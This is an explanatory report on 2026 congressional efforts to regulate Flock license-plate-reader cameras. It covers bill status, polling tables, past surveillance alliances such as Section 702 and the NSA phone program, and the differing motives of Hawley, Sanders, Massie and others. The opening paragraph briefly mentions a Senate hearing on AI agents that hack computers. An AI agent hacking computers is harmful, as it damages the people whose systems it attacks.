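It is unclear whether Hawley formally introduced the Stop Flock Abuse Act. By mid-October his office had not announced its introduction, though it had publicized a hearing on AI agents that hack computers and a bill with Chris Murphy on the same subject. Press accounts mention no bill number or cosponsor. Having no cosponsor would be unusual for Hawley, who has launched most of his technology bills with a Democrat.

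The House bills were further along, at least formally. Burchett's is H.R. 9800, Massie's H.R. 10221 and Steube's H.R. 10606. Besides Burlison and Khanna, Massie's original cosponsors were the Republicans Lauren Boebert, Paul Gosar, Chip Roy and Victoria Spartz. Self's were Eli Crane and Andrew Clyde. The Ban Flock Act began with three sponsors, none of them Republican. None of the press accounts reports a committee vote on any of these bills. The only committee vote in Congress on the subject in 2026 seems to have been in May, when a House committee rejected the Perry-García amendment, which Demand Progress had backed.

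Smalley wrote in October that leaders might not make time for votes in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. Meyer thought the Ban Flock Act was unlikely to advance in 2026 because Republicans controlled both chambers. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 expires with this Congress, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next one.

Democrats will then take over the Senate's committees, so Hawley will lose his chair and its power to call hearings. Sanders told Meyer before the election that regulating AI would be a priority for Democrats if they won the Senate. They will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump would have to sign any bill that passes. A limit on federal money looks like the easiest place to start. Sanders, Self, Massie and Burchett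 all propose one, and Britt already wants oversight of the grants. Steube told Focal News that the cameras were "probably one of the very few things that Bernie Sanders and I agree upon".

In the meantime, the FBI can go ahead with its plan to buy nationwide access to plate-reader data. Cox reports that two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Shontel Brown, wrote to Kash Patel to ask how the bureau intends to do it. The Ban Flock Act and Burchett's bill would forbid the purchase, and Self's bill would at least require agents to get a warrant before searching state and local records.

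## Why conservative populists and civil-liberties advocates agreed, and where they differ

Hawley is a conservative populist who sets ordinary citizens against concentrated power and will regulate business to protect them. Civil-liberties groups such as the ACLU and the Institute for Justice mainly defend people against the state. Both want legal limits on the plate-reader network. There are at least five explanations for their agreement: a shared belief in the Fourth Amendment, each party's fear of the other holding the data, hostility to venture-backed technology firms, public resentment of AI and data centers, and the November elections. Each fits some politicians better than others. Distrust of technology companies best explains Hawley's position, and the elections explain it less than his critics might expect.

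### What the polls found

YouGov has asked Americans about plate readers twice, so its surveys are the best guide to whether opinion has changed. In September 2025, 45 percent supported the cameras and 33 percent opposed them. In late August 2026, 38 percent favored their use "for law enforcement purposes" in their own community and 46 percent opposed it, according to Reason's *A new bill reflects the bipartisan backlash against Flock-enabled mass surveillance* (2026). The second survey had 20,000 respondents, according to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers*, so the swing is too large to be due to chance.

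Opposition rose by four points among Republicans, from 29 to 33 percent, and by 13 points among all adults. Republicans are roughly 30 percent of adults, so they account for only about one point of the 13-point increase. Most of the new opponents were Democrats and independents, even though many of the politicians attacking Flock in August were Republicans.

Other pollsters found a smaller gap between the parties. Data for Progress found almost none in August, when it asked for people's overall view of Flock's cameras. Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found that majorities of both parties were "concerned" about the cameras, though concern is weaker than opposition. Respondents opposed police use of the cameras by 23 points overall. "MAGA Republicans" were the exception, supporting it by 46 percent to 40, but a six-point gap in one subgroup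 of a 1,000-person sample could easily be chance.

Cygnal (2026), a Republican polling firm, found majority support for the cameras in both parties in July, before The Washington Post's investigation of police misuse. In August, CivicScience found more supporters than opponents, with Republicans the most favorable group.

State polls found more opposition. In Iowa, an Emerson College poll found voters opposed by more than two to one, according to Reason's *Iowa voters don't want police or Flock tracking their cars* (2026). In Wisconsin, Marquette University Law School's poll asked voters whether the cameras were an unacceptable violation of privacy or an important police tool. Interviewers first told them that Flock had 120,000 cameras that let the company and police track vehicles (Styf, *Wisconsin voters believe Flock cameras are invasion of privacy*, 2026), which probably pushed some people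 toward the privacy answer.

The National Policing Institute, a research organization that works with police, published a survey on 9 September. Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition* notes that the survey used an opt-in sample, so it has no conventional margin of error.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
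| YouGov, September 2025 | US adults | Police use of plate readers | 45% support, 33% oppose | 29% of Republicans oppose |
| Cygnal, July 2026 | National voters | Automatic license plate readers | 56% support | Support: 61% of Republicans, 56% of Democrats |
| CivicScience, August 2026 | US adults | Plate readers "such as Flock Safety" | 43% support, 36% oppose | Support: 59% of Republicans, 45% of Democrats |
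| YouGov, late August 2026 | 20,000 people | Use "for law enforcement purposes" in their community | 38% support, 46% oppose | 33% of Republicans oppose |
| Emerson College, late August to early September 2026 | 750 likely Iowa voters | Police use of plate readers | 26% support, 61% oppose | None given |
| National Policing Institute, published 9 September 2026 | 1,435 adults, opt-in | Police use in their community | 34.6% support, 54.4% oppose | None given |
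| Navigator Research, 10–14 September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Concern about the use of Flock cameras | 62% concerned | Concerned: 70% of independents, 66% of Democrats, 55% of Republicans |
| Marquette, reported 1 October 2026 | Registered Wisconsin voters | Unacceptable privacy violation or important police tool | 63% violation, 37% tool | None given |

Wording probably explains some of the spread, but perhaps not much. In the National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, accurate but one-sided arguments moved people's policy preferences by less than five points. The purpose of the cameras mattered far more. About 88 percent accepted police using them to find missing or abducted children, while fewer than 18 percent accepted their use to monitor protests.

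In the same survey, more than half of respondents opposed the cameras, but only a third wanted agencies to end existing programs. Nearly 45 percent would keep the programs with new restrictions, and another 16 percent would leave them as they are. On this evidence, the public is closer to Hawley's safeguards than to the ban that Sanders and the ACLU would prefer.

### A shared constitutional principle

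The Fourth Amendment explanation fits the civil-liberties groups well, since they have made the same argument against plate readers for years, under presidents of both parties. It also fits several House Republicans, including Self and Burchett, who filed their bills in July, before most of the stories about stalking by police. The Washington Examiner's *Your car is being tracked without a warrant* reports that Burchett's bill would also keep out of court any plate-reader data obtained by a federal agency.

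Thomas Massie, the Kentucky libertarian, had gone further by April. His Surveillance Accountability Act, introduced with Lauren Boebert, would require a judge's warrant for nearly any government search that intrudes on privacy. Its exceptions for emergencies, consent and things in plain view would not let the government collect or search plate-reader data about people who had not agreed to it. The bill rejects the "third-party doctrine", under which courts give people less protection for information they have shared with a business. Biometric Update's *US bill would require warrants for digital surveillance, biometric searches* reports that people could sue federal employees for violations.

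Hawley's position is harder to classify because he made a Fourth Amendment argument in his letter and op-ed, but press accounts of his bill don't mention a warrant requirement. His votes on federal surveillance, cast before Flock was a national issue, are closer to the Fourth Amendment principle than his bill is.

### Earlier alliances, 2013 to 2026

Left and right have opposed surveillance together before. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The next month two Michigan congressmen, the libertarian Republican Justin Amash and the liberal Democrat John Conyers, proposed an amendment to cut off money for the program. The House rejected it 217 to 205, but 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats voted for it against the wishes of both parties' leaders.

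Two years later the USA FREEDOM Act did end the bulk collection. Phone companies kept the records, and the government had to get a court order to search them for specific people or numbers. The House passed it by 338 to 88 and the Senate by 67 to 32. This time the reformers had a deadline, because the law the government used to justify the program was about to expire. A federal appeals court had also just ruled that the law had never authorized the program.

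But the compromise split the original allies. Conyers was one of its sponsors, while Amash and Massie voted against it because they thought it left too much surveillance in place. In the Senate, Rand Paul and Bernie Sanders voted no for similar reasons. The dispute over Flock similarly divides those who want safeguards from those who think safeguards legitimize the system, and Sanders is again in the second group.

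Hawley joined the Senate in 2019, so he took no part in either vote. In May 2020, Wyden and the Montana Republican Steve Daines proposed an amendment requiring the government to get a warrant before obtaining Americans' web-browsing and search histories. It received 59 of the 60 votes it needed, with four senators absent, including Sanders. Hawley voted for it. Dianne Feinstein and Mark Warner had backed his Do Not Track Act the year before, which would have limited what companies could do with data, but they voted against this limit on the government.

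The longest fight has been over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which dates from 2008. It lets the government collect the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. This includes messages that Americans send to those foreigners. The FBI can then search the collection for an American's name or email address, also without a warrant. Critics call this a "backdoor search", because the government would have needed a warrant to target that person directly.

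A Flock query raises a similar problem. Photographing a plate on a public road needs no warrant, just as collecting a foreigner's emails needs none. Critics object to what happens next, when an officer searches the stored records for one person. (Section 702 involves the content of private messages, though, which courts protect much more strongly than the location of a car.)

In April 2024 an amendment to require a warrant for these searches failed in the House on a tie vote, 212 to 212. Republicans favored it by 128 to 86, and Democrats opposed it by 126 to 84. The Biden administration lobbied against it, and Speaker Mike Johnson voted no. The Senate then rejected Durbin's warrant amendment, 50 to 42, and renewed the program for two years, 60 to 34. Hawley voted against the renewal.

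In 2013, 57 percent of voting Democrats and 41 percent of Republicans supported the Amash-Conyers amendment. In 2024, 40 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans supported the warrant rule. Many Republicans had come to distrust the FBI after it investigated Trump's 2016 campaign and made serious errors in its applications to wiretap a former adviser. That distrust explains the shift better than a reaction to who was in the White House, since a Democrat was president both times.

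The 2026 fight over renewing Section 702 followed the same lines. In March, Wyden and Mike Lee, a Utah conservative, introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would have renewed Section 702 until April 2030, added a warrant requirement, and barred federal law enforcement from buying personal data from data brokers. In April, 12 House Republicans blocked a vote on Johnson's renewal bill because it had no limits on backdoor searches, Biometric Update reported. The Lee-Wyden bill might also have affected the FBI's plan to buy nationwide access to plate readers, depending on how it defined a data broker.

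These alliances did best when a surveillance law was about to expire, because Congress then had to pass something and a small group could demand changes. Opponents of plate readers have no such deadline. Congress never authorized the network, as Hawley complains, so it has nothing to renew, and the cameras stay if it does nothing.

### Fear of the other side

Hawley has a personal reason to distrust official access to private records. In October 2025 Senate Republicans revealed that the FBI had obtained phone records for him and seven other Republican senators while investigating the effort to overturn the 2020 election. The records showed whom the senators had called and when, but not what they had said. The Senate then added a provision to a funding law letting senators sue the government over such seizures. House Republicans objected, and Representative Mike Flood predicted that angry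 constituents would force the Senate to undo the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Republican Predicts Backlash in Phone Record Lawsuit Fight* (2025).

Hawley did not mention any of this in his op-ed on Flock, so a connection is plausible but unproven. At the hearing, he responded to Cory Booker's question about abortion patients with an example about gun owners, warning that a future government could use the data against his own side.

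Democrats had more immediate fears, because the administration they distrusted was already in office. In a National Policing Institute survey, concern that plate data could reach ICE differed by 71.6 points between very liberal and conservative respondents, the widest political gap in the survey. The country as a whole was almost evenly divided when YouGov (2025) asked 8,832 adults whether local governments should share plate data with federal agencies for immigration enforcement. Neither side got more than 45 percent.

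Fear of the other party doesn't fully explain Republican opposition. If Republicans worried only about Democrats having the data, they should have felt safest in 2026, with Trump in the White House, but that was the year prominent Republicans turned against the cameras. Local control may explain part of this, since a conservative driving through a Democratic city has no say over its police. But it doesn't explain why DeSantis revoked the permits in a state he governed.

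Police officers can also worry about who searches the camera data. Smalley points to the police union in Washington, D.C., which opposed the use of Flock cameras to investigate officers. This is weak evidence that police in general want limits, because the union was objecting to its own members being targets. Sheriff Teeple, who told the Senate that Flock had misled him, and Sheriff Waters of Jacksonville, who stopped all plate reading, are better examples. But police groups in Texas call the cameras a critical tool for solving crimes and finding missing people, according to *Would Flock Camera Limits Hurt Law Enforcement?*.

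### Technology firms, AI and data centers

Caitlin Dewey of Vox, quoted by Reason, observed that critics on the right usually attack the cameras as government overreach, while those on the left link them to corporate surveillance, racist policing, abortion and immigration. That division fits Massie and Wyden well but not Hawley. He wrote more about Flock's valuation, possible data sales and overseas gig workers than about police power, and he said he wanted police "to have the tools they need". On corporate power he is closer to Sanders, who blamed "AI oligarchs" for giving the government the means to track people.

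Hostility to companies also explains Hawley's actions better than the other theories do. It fits his ban on selling driver data to private buyers, his demand for investors' names and his decision to leave searches under police control. It also fits nearly everything he had done since 2017. But the label "venture-backed" is too narrow, because he also pursued Motorola Solutions and Axon, which are established public companies.

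The cameras also became a national issue when many voters were already angry about AI. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) described Flock as the next target of populist anger at technology, alongside data centers. In Missouri, SLU/YouGov Poll's *Amendment 3 Falls to a Dead Heat* (2026) found that 68 percent of likely voters opposed a data center in their community in August, up 17 points from February, while 17 percent supported one. In Wisconsin, 70 percent said in February that the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, according to FOX6's *Data centers, ICE disapproval in Wisconsin* (2026), and 63 percent later called Flock's cameras an unacceptable violation.

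The similar numbers do not show that the same people hold both views or that one view caused the other. A pollster would have to ask the same respondents about both and check whether people who dislike AI are more hostile to the cameras than others of the same age and party.

People's stated reasons suggest that AI is not their main concern. Navigator Research gave respondents eight worries about Flock and asked for their top three. About a third chose the collection of data on innocent people, and similar shares chose the lack of consent and the government's ability to track where people go every day. All three complaints could have been made about the plate readers of 2013. Only about a quarter chose stalking, despite all the news about it. Resentment of AI probably did more to draw journalists' and candidates' attention to Flock than to make drivers dislike being recorded. *The bipartisan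 rise of Flock cameras as a political issue* (Merica, 2026) gives a broader version of this explanation, in which old fears of a surveillance state combined with a new distrust of institutions and technology.

### The elections and the charge of opportunism

Many politicians took up the issue shortly before elections. On 23 August, Axios' *Flock camera backlash adds fuel to midterm anti-AI frenzy* (2026) described candidates trying to harness a "sudden groundswell" of anger. PBS's *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* reported that Rhode Island Governor Dan McKee stopped the camera rollout shortly before his Democratic primary. His opponent, Helena Foulkes, questioned his motives but agreed that the state needed to review how the data was used. NPR's *Flock cameras draw opposition from across the political spectrum* (2026) reported that Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro,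 said he would welcome a bipartisan bill to ban the cameras.

Some voters did want politicians to oppose the cameras. In Iowa, Jacqueline Thompson, a church elder and self-described centrist Democrat, told Reason that she had worried about government surveillance for years and was pleased that others were now "jumping on the bandwagon". Iowans had reason to question how police used the cameras. A University of Iowa law professor's study found that at least 62 agencies in the state had searched other agencies' Flock databases, including some agencies that had no cameras of their own.

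Politicians who came to oppose the cameras late may still be sincere. Calvin Callahan, a Republican state representative in Wisconsin, once sponsored a bill to fund Flock cameras through grants. He now says they have become "far more invasive" and plans to hold a hearing on them in January. The reports of misuse in 2026 were new information, and the hearing will come too late to win him votes in the election.

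Critics could make a reasonable case against Hawley. Civil-liberties groups had been warning about the cameras for years, but he opened his investigation only after The Washington Post's stories, Tucker Carlson's mockery and a wave of cancellations. In the SLU/YouGov Poll, his approval in Missouri had fallen from 53 percent in February to 47 percent in August. He announced a bill at the height of the coverage and may not have introduced it.

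However, Missouri re-elected him in 2024, so he does not face voters again until 2030. He may be thinking of higher office, but attacking the cameras is a risky way to win a Republican primary. In YouGov's August survey, only a third of Republicans opposed police use of them. On 13 September, Trump told reporters, "I sort of like them," citing law enforcement. Hawley still held his hearing ten days later and announced the bill the following week. His 2020 and 2024 votes also show that he supported limits on government searches when there was much less publicity to gain, so publicity explains his timing better than it explains his position.

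Massie had even less to gain. He lost his primary in May to a Trump-backed challenger, according to Fortune's *Anti Trump Republicans are dead pols walking* (2026), and introduced the Flock-Off Act more than three months later. When he leaves Congress in January, the alliance will lose one of its most consistent members.

### Libertarians, populists and the police-first right

Republicans who criticize Flock want different things. Libertarians such as Massie see the state as the main danger, and want judges to approve searches and the federal government to stop paying for cameras. Massie's cosponsor Eric Burlison said federal money should not build a surveillance state that tracks law-abiding people. Neither the Flock-Off Act nor Self's PRIVACY Act would limit how long a private company could keep a record.

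Hawley would do that. As a populist, he is comfortable with rules for business, and in 2023 he proposed a federal licensing body for AI. He is more cautious about restricting the police. His bill would add paperwork and audits to their searches but let officers decide whether to search.

Other conservatives put policing first, as Trump has for decades. Reason's *Trump backs Flock cameras, continuing his long-time support for unchecked police power* (2026) reports that he promoted stop and frisk nationwide in 2016, three years after a federal judge found New York's version unconstitutional. In 2024 he said police should be free to be "extraordinarily rough". FBI director Kash Patel defended the cameras more mildly in his Senate testimony. Katie Britt is between this group and Hawley because she praises the cameras' results but wants oversight of the money.

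Civil-liberties advocates and Democrats are also divided. The ACLU wants a ban, but the Institute for Justice would let police keep the cameras if they got warrants for most historical searches. Shapiro would ban Flock, while Denver's Democratic mayor moved to replace it with another supplier's plate readers. Several civil-liberties groups opposed Hawley's GUARD Act, a bill on children and chatbots.

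### What they still disagree about

The two sides disagree most about whether the network should exist. Hawley thinks Congress can make it safe, while Sanders and the ACLU think collecting the records is itself the danger. The National Policing Institute's survey results support Hawley's approach, but they also suggest a weakness in his bill. Asked which measure would most raise their confidence, 41.8 percent of respondents picked independent external audits, the most common choice. Under Hawley's bill, as reporters describe it, police supervisors would conduct the audits.

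The libertarian Republicans and the Institute for Justice are closer to each other on warrants than either is to Hawley. Self, Steube and Massie have all proposed requiring warrants, mainly for federal agents, while Hawley would leave approval to the police.

Immigration could break the alliance fastest. Even Massie's Flock-Off Act makes an exception for cameras near the border, while Sanders's bill exempts only tolls. Hawley has avoided the subject, and his bill would let local police run searches for ICE with a supervisor's approval. Most Democrats who joined the campaign in 2025 did so to stop such searches.

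A warrant rule would restrict immigration enforcement because overstaying a visa is a civil violation and not in itself a crime. An agent looking for someone who had only overstayed would often have no grounds for a criminal search warrant. If Self's bill applied to such cases, it would limit enforcement more than many of his Republican colleagues would probably accept. An immigration exception might win those colleagues back, but it would drive away Wyden and the ACLU.

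The allies also disagree about whether to fear the company or the government more. If a city built its own cameras, stored the records on its own servers and never sold them, most of Hawley's complaints about investors, data sales and foreign contractors would no longer apply. Massie and the ACLU would still object, because police could look up where anyone had driven. If Flock instead stopped serving police and sold only to shopping centers and homeowners' associations, Hawley would probably open another investigation, but Massie's bills would mostly not apply unless the government asked for the records.
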